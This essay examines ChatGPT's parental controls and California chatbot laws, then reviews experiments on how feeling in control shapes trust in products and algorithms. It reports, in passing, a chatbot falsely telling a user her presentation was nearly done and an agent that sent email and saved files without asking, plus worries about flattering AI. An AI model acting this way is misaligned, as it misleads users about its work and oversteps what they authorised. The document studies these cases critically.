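Lawmakers who limit when products can contact users have mostly focused on social media. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs California bill to limit 'addictive' social media feeds for kids* (2024) reports that California's SB 976 bans notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. and during the school day. An amendment to the Illinois General Assembly's bill *HB5511* proposed a longer overnight period, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

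Limits on notifications help a teenager who would have slept if her phone hadn't buzzed, but only a limit on access would stop one who is already using ChatGPT at 1 a.m.

### Linking a parent's account

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, either a parent or a teenager invites the other to link accounts, and the other must accept. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so a second parent cannot change the settings or receive alerts while the first is linked.

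OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the first options. Parents could schedule quiet hours, turn off voice mode, image generation or memory, and keep their teenager's conversations out of model training. Turning off memory stops personalization but doesn't erase past chats. OpenAI has since added settings for connected health records, study mode, and ChatGPT Work's access to the web. While their accounts are linked to a parent's, teenagers can see which settings are on but can't change those the parent manages.

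Most of the restrictions are off by default. If the caterer links the accounts and changes nothing else, her son gets stronger content safeguards and she gets safety alerts, but he has no quiet hours. Memory stays on in most places, and OpenAI may use his conversations to improve its models.

Some protections no longer depend on a parent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. This version applies the content safeguards automatically. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors have to verify their age to leave the teen version.

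The caterer can test quiet hours by trying to open ChatGPT on her son's phone after 10 p.m. She would learn whether the block works on his account, but not whether he has a second account or uses another chatbot.

### What parents see, and when OpenAI alerts them

Parents can't read a linked teenager's conversations or monitor their activity in real time. In its instructions, OpenAI also doesn't mention any report of how long the teenager used ChatGPT or whether they tried to open it during quiet hours. Parents can set a limit, but they have no activity log to check whether it made a difference.

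OpenAI may alert her in a few serious situations:

| Situation | What happens before the alert | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Serious self-harm concern | Trained reviewers assess it | OpenAI warns that it may miss some cases |
| Possible disordered eating | Trained reviewers assess it | Covers ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or Codex |
| Conversations about acts of violence | OpenAI permanently closes the account | The review may differ from the one for self-harm |
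| Serious concern about harm to others | ChatGPT ends the conversation or suspends the account | Covers ordinary chats, not voice mode, ChatGPT Work or Codex; not yet available to everyone |

The alert includes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it doesn't quote the conversation. When OpenAI introduced the alerts, it acknowledged that some would be false alarms and argued that it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. But if the son had asked about an eating disorder for a school essay and a reviewer misread the chat, his mother would receive a frightening message without a transcript to check it against.

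Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, so the controls depend on the son's continued consent. If he unlinks them, OpenAI notifies his mother, but she can no longer manage his settings and the safety alerts stop. He can also use connected health records again if she had blocked them. The weakness is that a teenager who is planning to hurt himself and doesn't want his mother to know can turn off the alerts first, and she wouldn't learn why he had unlinked.

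### Break reminders

A break reminder suggests stopping but lets the user continue. OpenAI introduced these reminders for users of any age who had very long conversations. On July 16, OpenAI announced more frequent ones for teenagers in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), and ChatGPT for Teens included them the following month. NBC Palm Springs reports that they appear after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period.

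Counting use within a period prevents a short pause from resetting the total. If the son chats from 7:00 to 8:00, has dinner, and chats again from 8:30 to 9:00, he reaches 90 minutes and should get a reminder. But if he chats for 80 minutes after school and another 80 minutes late in the evening, he gets none, even though he has used ChatGPT for two hours and 40 minutes that day.

OpenAI could test whether the reminders shorten use by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users and comparing how long each half spent on ChatGPT. It would have to measure time rather than responses to the reminders, because a teenager may dismiss one and leave five minutes later, or accept one and return just as quickly. Ideally, it would also ask both groups about other chatbots, since some teenagers may switch to one during a break from ChatGPT.

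Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a coding agent's dangerous command after answering many permission prompts, and people may learn to dismiss ChatGPT's break reminders in the same way. However, teenagers see far fewer reminders than programmers see permission prompts, and wanting to continue a conversation is different from being tired of interruptions. The comparison therefore can't show how large the risk is.

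### Limits that few families set

Quiet hours don't depend on a teenager's willingness to stop, but they apply only if the teenager links to a parent and the parent sets them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenage users, 300 link to a parent, and 100 of those have parents who set quiet hours. Thirty of the 100 get around them with another account or another chatbot, so quiet hours keep 70 of the 1,000, or 7%, off chatbots at night. If nobody got around them, that would rise only to 10%. In this example, making quiet hours harder to avoid would achieve much less than persuading more parents to use them.

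Real figures for each step would show whether the same is true of ChatGPT. OpenAI's July post reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Neither that post nor the August announcement gives the number of families who have linked accounts or set quiet hours. OpenAI has promised to "measure and publish" what it learns, and those two counts would be a useful start.

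Avoiding the limits probably requires little technical skill. The son can unlink his account, though his mother will find out. He can open a new account with a false birth date, though OpenAI's age estimate may still identify him as a teenager. He can also switch to a different company's chatbot, which neither OpenAI nor his mother's settings can prevent. Quiet hours could still work for a tired teenager who opens ChatGPT out of habit, because he may go to bed instead of looking for a way around them.

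### Whom the controls serve

Parental controls can serve the parent, the teenager and OpenAI, but not always at the same time. A mother may set quiet hours because she wants her son to sleep. He may agree with her in the morning but not at midnight, in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI benefits if the controls persuade parents to allow ChatGPT at home, and it can cite them when critics or courts ask what it has done to protect children. Several families have sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT contributed to harm. The company disputes their claims.

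The main argument for treating the controls as oversight is that ChatGPT enforces them, so a parent doesn't have to take away a teenager's phone or get them to agree each night to stop. The alerts can also bring in an adult when a chatbot's reply isn't enough. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child safety group that advised OpenAI, called the controls "a good starting point" and said they work best alongside family rules and regular conversations about AI.

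But the caterer's controls are more accurately described as a time limit with an emergency alarm than as oversight, which normally includes knowing what is happening. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply here, the people in charge should be able to monitor a system as well as interrupt it. The caterer can interrupt ChatGPT on a schedule but can't monitor it. If it gave her son bad advice about a diet at 4 p.m., quiet hours would not help, and she might never hear of it.

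OpenAI could close this gap by showing parents the chats, but that would probably do more harm than good. A 15-year-old may ask a chatbot about his sexuality or a parent's drinking because he can't yet ask anyone at home. If he knew his mother could read the conversation, he might not ask anyone. A summary of the hours he used ChatGPT would intrude much less and still show her whether her limits were working.

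A teenager's chats are private from his parents but not from OpenAI. The company's reviewers examine the situation before it sends an alert about self-harm, so a stranger may learn more about a crisis than a parent does. This may be the right arrangement in an emergency, but a teenager who is told only that his parents can't see his chats could easily think that nobody can.

The more serious objection is that parental controls can shift responsibility from OpenAI to parents. OpenAI designs ChatGPT, chooses its defaults and has the data on how teenagers use it, while parents have only a page of settings and perhaps an evening to learn them. If something goes wrong while quiet hours are off, the company can answer that the setting was available. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that experts want the company to prove that it can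 be trusted before such products are accepted. Governor Gavin Newsom said "Parents can't compete" when he signed a group of child safety laws in September 2026, making a similar point about technology companies in general.

This objection shows that a child's safety shouldn't depend on a parent finding a setting. OpenAI has partly addressed this by making its content safeguards automatic. Parental controls can still be useful, because parents know things that OpenAI doesn't, such as when their child goes to bed and whether he has an exam.

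### California's first chatbot law

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* reproduces the rule. ChatGPT's reminders for teenagers come sooner than the law requires.

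Many child safety advocates thought SB 243 was too weak. They had supported it at first but withdrew their support after late changes that won over a technology industry group (CalMatters, 2025). Some backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom vetoed it and promised to build on SB 243 instead.

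In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that centered on letting parents monitor and limit their children's use (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure*, 2026). Other child safety advocates criticized the measure, and it did not go ahead. The legislature then passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

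### From reminders to default limits

Adam's Law relies less on parents than the ballot measure would have, because its limits apply even if no parent does anything. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the full text, lists defaults that only a parent can change. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, as Lecher's account of the law implies, OpenAI will have to change several of its settings for teenagers:

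| | ChatGPT for teenagers in late 2026 | California's default from July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | On in most places | Off |
| One continuous session | Break reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours | One hour at most |
| Total use per day | No daily cap among the parental controls | Two hours at most |
| Push notifications | No setting among the parental controls | Off |
| If no parent has linked an account | The teenager manages most settings himself | The defaults stay in place |

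Parents will be able to relax each default, and companies will have to let them block access completely for children under 16. The law doesn't define "continuous," so a company might treat a five-minute pause as the end of a session, though the daily limit would still apply.

A default limit of two hours a day could be too short for some teenagers. A boy who spends that long preparing for a chemistry exam may be unable to ask ChatGPT anything else until the next day, unless his mother has raised the limit. However, she is more likely to notice a default that is too strict than one that is too loose, because she will probably hear about a limit that stops his homework but may never learn that he was chatting until 2 a.m.

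Currently, the son can escape his mother's settings by unlinking his account. From July 2027, unlinking would leave him under the state's default limits with nobody able to raise them, so he would have a reason to stay linked and negotiate. He would also have more reason to pretend to be an adult. Companies must check users' ages, mainly through signals from the phone's operating system or app store, or apply the protections to everyone. Because the daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, he could still spend two hours with ChatGPT and another two with a competitor.

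Adam's Law replaces SB 243's three-hour rule with a duty to provide "usage reminders" at no set interval. The deletion of the old rule has no starting date of its own, so it would normally take effect on January 1, 2027, but the new duty doesn't begin until July 1. In the six months between, companion chatbots in California might not have to give minors break reminders.

### Checks on the companies

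The law also requires companies to promote the controls to parents. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test whether groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Independent audits of compliance start by 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over some violations that cause actual harm. Complying with Adam's Law doesn't excuse a company from its duties under other laws, which makes it harder to shift responsibility to parents.

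A usability test will show whether parents can find the daily limit, but not whether the limit improves their child's sleep or leads the child to use another chatbot. The law doesn't specifically require companies to measure those effects.

Under the text of the law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat, but the law lets them choose. A company should not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, for example because the child has written about violence at home. It must tell the child when it is notifying a parent.

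After such an alert, the company must keep for at least three years any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. The same applies if the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed himself because of his conversations with the chatbot. The law also preserves parents' existing right to request their child's personal data. A teenager who deletes one of these conversations may believe it is gone while the company is legally required to keep it. His parent may also be able to request data that the parental controls would never show her.

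## Experiments on the feeling of control

Controls can persuade people to use a product as well as protect them while they use it. A mother who can set quiet hours may be readier to allow ChatGPT at home, and a delete button may encourage her to ask it about her own health. The argument that controls build trust in this way has three steps:

1. A control makes people feel in control.
2. People who feel in control trust the product more, use it more or tell it more.
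3. They are right to do so only if the control works.

Researchers can test the first two claims by giving some people a control and others none. To test the last claim, they also have to check whether people with the control ended up better off. The most informative experiments involve survey answers and forecasts rather than chatbots. Surveys and interviews with AI users are closer to the subject, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

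### Certain and random publication

In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether students who felt more in control of their personal information would reveal more of it. In the first of three experiments, 132 students filled in a survey for a campus networking website supposedly about to launch. They could skip any of the 40 questions, some of which were intrusive. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other group that it would publish a random half of them.

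Random selection halved the chance that anyone would see a student's answers, but it also left the decision to a lottery. Students who faced the lottery revealed less despite the lower risk. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, while students who were sure of publication answered 80.8%. If the site had launched as described, it would have published answers to about 81% of the intrusive questions for the group that was sure of publication and about 31% for the lottery group.

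The difference probably doesn't come from students putting less effort into a profile that might never appear. Both groups wrote about the same amount in reply to open-ended questions, and the difference was larger for intrusive questions than for harmless ones. It is harder to rule out that students found it odd for a website to publish profiles by lottery and trusted it less for that reason.

The second experiment, with 200 students, confirmed that the lottery made people feel less in control. It also varied whether the site was visible only to students or to faculty as well. Adding faculty led students to answer fewer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but made less difference when it was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that feeling in control of publication distracted students from who would read their answers. The evidence for this distraction is weaker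 than for the main effect, because the result only just reached statistical significance and two of the published figures for the certain group don't match each other.

### A box for every answer

In announcing the research, Carnegie Mellon University (2012) reported that users with more privacy controls share more sensitive information. Only the third experiment tested this directly, since the first two took control away. In the third, 134 students answered ten yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. For one group, answering a question automatically gave the researchers permission to publish the answer in a research bulletin. Other students had to tick a box to give permission, either one box for all their answers or one for each question.

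The boxes could only add protection, because students who had them could answer a question and still refuse publication. Yet students with a single box disclosed about 25 percentage points more than those without one, and students with a box for each question disclosed about 36 points more. Every student with a single box ticked it to permit publication. Everyone in one group also permitted publication of their gender, age and country of birth, although this would make them much easier to identify.

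Brandimarte and colleagues call this the control paradox, in which protection that makes people feel safer can lead them to take more risk. The boxes worked, but they governed only the release of information. Students could not control who read the bulletin or what readers did with it. A control can therefore work as promised and still encourage people to trust too much if the main danger comes later.

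Less worry explains only part of the effect. When the researchers controlled for students' privacy concerns, the 25-point increase fell to 22 points and the 36-point increase to 30. Perhaps some students treated each box as a request and ticked it to be helpful.

The three experiments support one another, but the same team ran all of them with students. Masur and Ranzini repeated three other well-known studies of disclosure on social networks, though not the control paradox. Most of the original effects replicated, but people with greater privacy concern disclosed more, rather than less as expected. This is another reason to doubt that controls increase disclosure mainly by reducing worry.

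The experiments show that students responded to a feature that should not have made them less careful, and gave too little weight to features that mattered. They do not show that anyone revealed too much, and Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for judging that.

### Adjusting a forecast by two points

Forecasts have a correct answer, which makes it easier to judge whether people's trust was justified. People also show algorithm aversion in forecasting: after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, they avoid it even though it does better than they do.

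Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a math test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. They knew the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, or places on a scale of 100. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

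Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested the idea again with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average.

| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't adjust it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles) or 73% (half the forecasts, by any amount) |
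| Dietvorst and colleagues, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5) or 68% (up to 2) |
| Bohlen and colleagues, 280 people online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bikes) |

The two-percentile limit let people correct at most about a ninth of the model's average error, yet nearly as many chose the model under it as under a limit five times as large. On average, they used only 1.33 of their two points. If people had chosen the model mainly because they expected to fix its mistakes, the larger limit should have been more popular, so having some control apparently mattered more to them than how much they had. However, the researchers inferred this from people's choices and didn't ask how much control they felt.

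The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further study, the option to adjust the forecasts raised the share of people who chose another person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model would work as well as letting people adjust it. They showed some participants charts of how weather, time of day and other factors affected its predictions. The model was chosen by 64% of those who saw the charts and 60% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and people saw the charts only once, before choosing.

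### When the extra trust is justified

People who could adjust the model made better forecasts in both studies, mainly because more of them used it. In the second round of a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 818 people, those who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who used the model were off by about 18, whether they left its forecasts unchanged or adjusted them by up to ten percentiles. With errors of that size, if allowing small adjustments raises use of such a model from 47% to 70%, the average error falls from about 21 percentiles to about 20.

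Using a model more can also make results worse. If the model were off by 30 percentiles, raising its use from 47% to 70% would increase the average error from about 27 to about 28 percentiles. People may well avoid a model that inaccurate if they know its record, but users of an AI product seldom have an error figure like 17.5 percentiles to go by.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a less favorable result with the same math-test task. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between forecasts from a model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When participants had to accept the forecasts unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the forecasts freely, that share rose by seven percentage points, and their confidence in the final forecasts rose from 41 to 48 out of 100.

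But the adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, so people's extra confidence was unjustified even though the control worked perfectly. People were also less likely to adjust forecasts with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to adjust them by less. They received no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to learn which forecasts were bad.

The two results are compatible. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people's main alternative to the model was their own forecast, which was usually worse, so anything that encouraged them to use the model helped. Sele and Chugunova offered two equally good sources, so choosing the model more often brought no benefit, and poor adjustments still did harm. But adjustments aren't always harmful. Of the 280 people who predicted bike rentals, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to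 its predictions.

### What chatbot users report

These experiments can't show whether people who use chatbots feel in control of them. *Verification Without Distrust* surveyed 153 chatbot users, whose average rating was 4.22 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.33 for perceived control, a fairly large gap by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.72). Part of the gap may come from the wording, since users answered different questions for the two ratings.

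People who used the available controls more felt only slightly more in control. Perceived control correlated at 0.30 with being comfortable correcting the chatbot, 0.19 with wanting to approve its automated actions, and 0.06 with double-checking its answers. Corrections may add little to the feeling of control because they often don't last. Some respondents wanted the chatbot to remember corrections so that it wouldn't repeat mistakes.

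The survey also gives only limited support to the idea that people who feel in control trust more. It doesn't report the correlation between trust and perceived control, but that correlation can't exceed about 0.37, because trust and four kinds of checking and correcting together explained only 14% of the variation in perceived control. Each rating came from a single question, which tends to weaken correlations, and most respondents were students who used chatbots daily.

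Interviews suggest a closer connection between control and trust for some people. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries from 24 people who regularly turned to AI for emotional support, then interviewed them. Learning to shape the AI's replies was part of how 17 of them came to trust it. One participant said that "the specificity of my instructions makes me trust the AI a bit more". That added trust may be reasonable if the instructions produce better advice. But they might also produce more agreeable advice, and half the participants worried that the AI told people what they wanted to hear.

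### Delegation regret

In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, 20 students used OpenClaw, an agent that sent an email without showing it to them first. On this task, their trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) and their wish to approve the agent's actions was highest (4.65). On the next task, a comparison of internship offers, trust was 3.95 and the wish for approval was 2.50. The students seem to have objected to one kind of action without losing trust in the whole agent.

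Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. A user feels it when an agent does a task competently but takes a step she would not have authorized if it had asked. For example, one student thought it was risky to let OpenClaw send the email unchecked but added that "it did a good job". In a milder case, the agent planned a schedule, and eight students were surprised to find that it had also saved a file nobody had requested.

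Some of the lost trust may reflect disappointment with the email itself rather than regret about authorization, since students rated the agent's success at 3.70 on that task and at least 4.30 on every other task.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview. A unanimous result is informative even in a sample this small. If these were a random sample of similar students, at least 83% of that wider group would probably object to the missing confirmation too. But they were all computer science undergraduates at one university, and they did the tasks in the same order with a single agent. The study can therefore show that delegation regret exists and was common in this setting, but not how common it is among people outside computer science or people who have used an agent for a year.

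The study also had no comparison group whose agent showed a preview, so it doesn't prove that a preview would have restored trust. Fifteen of the students asked for better previews, but a control that people want may make little difference to them. The next experiment should give half the participants a preview, plant an error in some of the emails, and measure whether the preview raises trust and whether people catch the error.

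### Feeling capable despite mistakes

Some people keep using AI without trusting it at all. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, several of them from Google, interviewed participants at home and at work in 2025. Participants often felt that AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to act and shape their own lives. This differs from perceived control over a product, because a person can feel more capable with a chatbot that she can't reliably steer.

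These gains often mattered more to participants than errors did. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including in leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

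If many people think this way, continued use is poor evidence that they trust a product or its controls. However, the researchers recruited people who used chatbots every day. This excluded anyone who had stopped using them after a serious error, so the study can't show that errors rarely drive people away.

Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be gains in confidence rather than skill. Several participants shared this concern. One enjoyed the help with data analysis but caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. To find out whether people had become more capable, researchers would have to measure their performance with and without the chatbot over months.

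### Who takes the blame

Feeling in control can also affect whom people hold responsible. In the study by Volpato and colleagues, 21 of the 24 participants described being aware of their control over conversations with AI. Many thought this made the user mainly responsible if things went badly. One argued that nobody had forced the user to follow the AI's advice. But most of them were thinking of an imaginary user, and might have judged differently if the advice had harmed them personally.

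Some people blame themselves for what a chatbot does. A woman in the study by Beacock and colleagues kept revising a work email with ChatGPT, got stuck, and berated herself for wasting time. A salesman in the same study switched to a competitor when ChatGPT got stuck. Because the researchers attribute this difference to people's confidence in their own judgment, the study doesn't show that a feeling of control causes self-blame. It does suggest that the users quickest to accept blame may be the least likely to question the product.

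A control shifts blame to users without giving them power when a company can point to their choice even though that choice could not have prevented the harm. Suppose the caterer uses an AI tool that forecasts how many portions to cook and lets her change the number by at most two. It predicts 200 portions for a wedding, she lowers this to 198, and the guests eat 140. If the company describes the final number as her decision, she takes the blame for 58 wasted portions, although she made the largest cut the tool allowed.

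A wider limit would help the caterer only if she could tell that the forecast was wrong. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could change forecasts by any amount but still tended to leave the worst ones alone. Likewise, a user who approves an unreadable command could refuse it, but she lacks the information to know that she should. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* also reports that people's decisions can depend on whether they give their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's. If the caterer sees "200" before making her own estimate, the forecast may influence the judgment that is supposed to correct it.

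Brandimarte and colleagues observed that companies deflect criticism about privacy by talking about control. They cite Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2010 described privacy controls as a way to have "more confidence as you share things on Facebook". In their experiments, greater confidence came with more disclosure. If the same happens on Facebook, the company gains the information, while users may seem responsible for sharing it.

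It would be fairer to hold users responsible for choices they understood and could have made differently. The company would remain responsible for the default setting, the control's limits and the information shown with the control. The OpenClaw student would probably agree, since they told the agent to send the email but still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

### Deceptive reassurance or a useful choice

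A control that changes very little can look like a trick. On this view, the two-percentile adjustment is a form of reassurance that gets people to accept a model they would otherwise reject, and it would work just as well for a bad model. The opposing view is that people often reject good tools for poor reasons, so a small but real choice does them a favor. High ratings of perceived control can't settle the question, because both views predict them. Participants gave high ratings to all three designs in Yan's permission experiment, although people with standing rules blocked the least overreach. The two views do differ on other points:

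| Test | Deceptive reassurance predicts | A useful choice predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People learn exactly how little the control does | They lose interest in the product | Most still choose it |
| People see the product make mistakes | They feel misled and leave | Many stay, if it still beats the alternative |
| Researchers compare results | People with the control do no better, or do worse | People with the control do better |
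| The product is bad | The control attracts people anyway | The control attracts few people |

The forecasting experiments support the second view on the first three tests. Participants knew the limit on their adjustments and the model's average error before they chose. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, they learned after ten forecasts how far off they had been. Of those who had been able to adjust the model by up to ten percentiles, 53% chose to do so again. People who had been able to adjust the model were also more willing to use it without adjustments (30%, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to). They may have learned that they didn't need the control, but the others had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback on how poor their forecasts might have been.

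The earlier studies of social media feeds fit the first view better, because even controls that did nothing raised satisfaction. A later study found a much smaller effect, though. The disclosure experiments fall between the two views. The students' boxes were real and honestly described, but they encouraged people to take a risk the boxes didn't cover.

None of these experiments tested whether a control helps people rely more on a good system than on a bad one. That test matters most for AI products, because users often can't judge their quality. Researchers could give people either a good assistant or a bad one, with a strong control, a weak one, a dummy that does nothing, or no control, and tell only half of them how much the control does. If a weak control made people equally willing to rely on both assistants, it would be hard to argue that it helped them, even if everyone who had it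 felt more in control.
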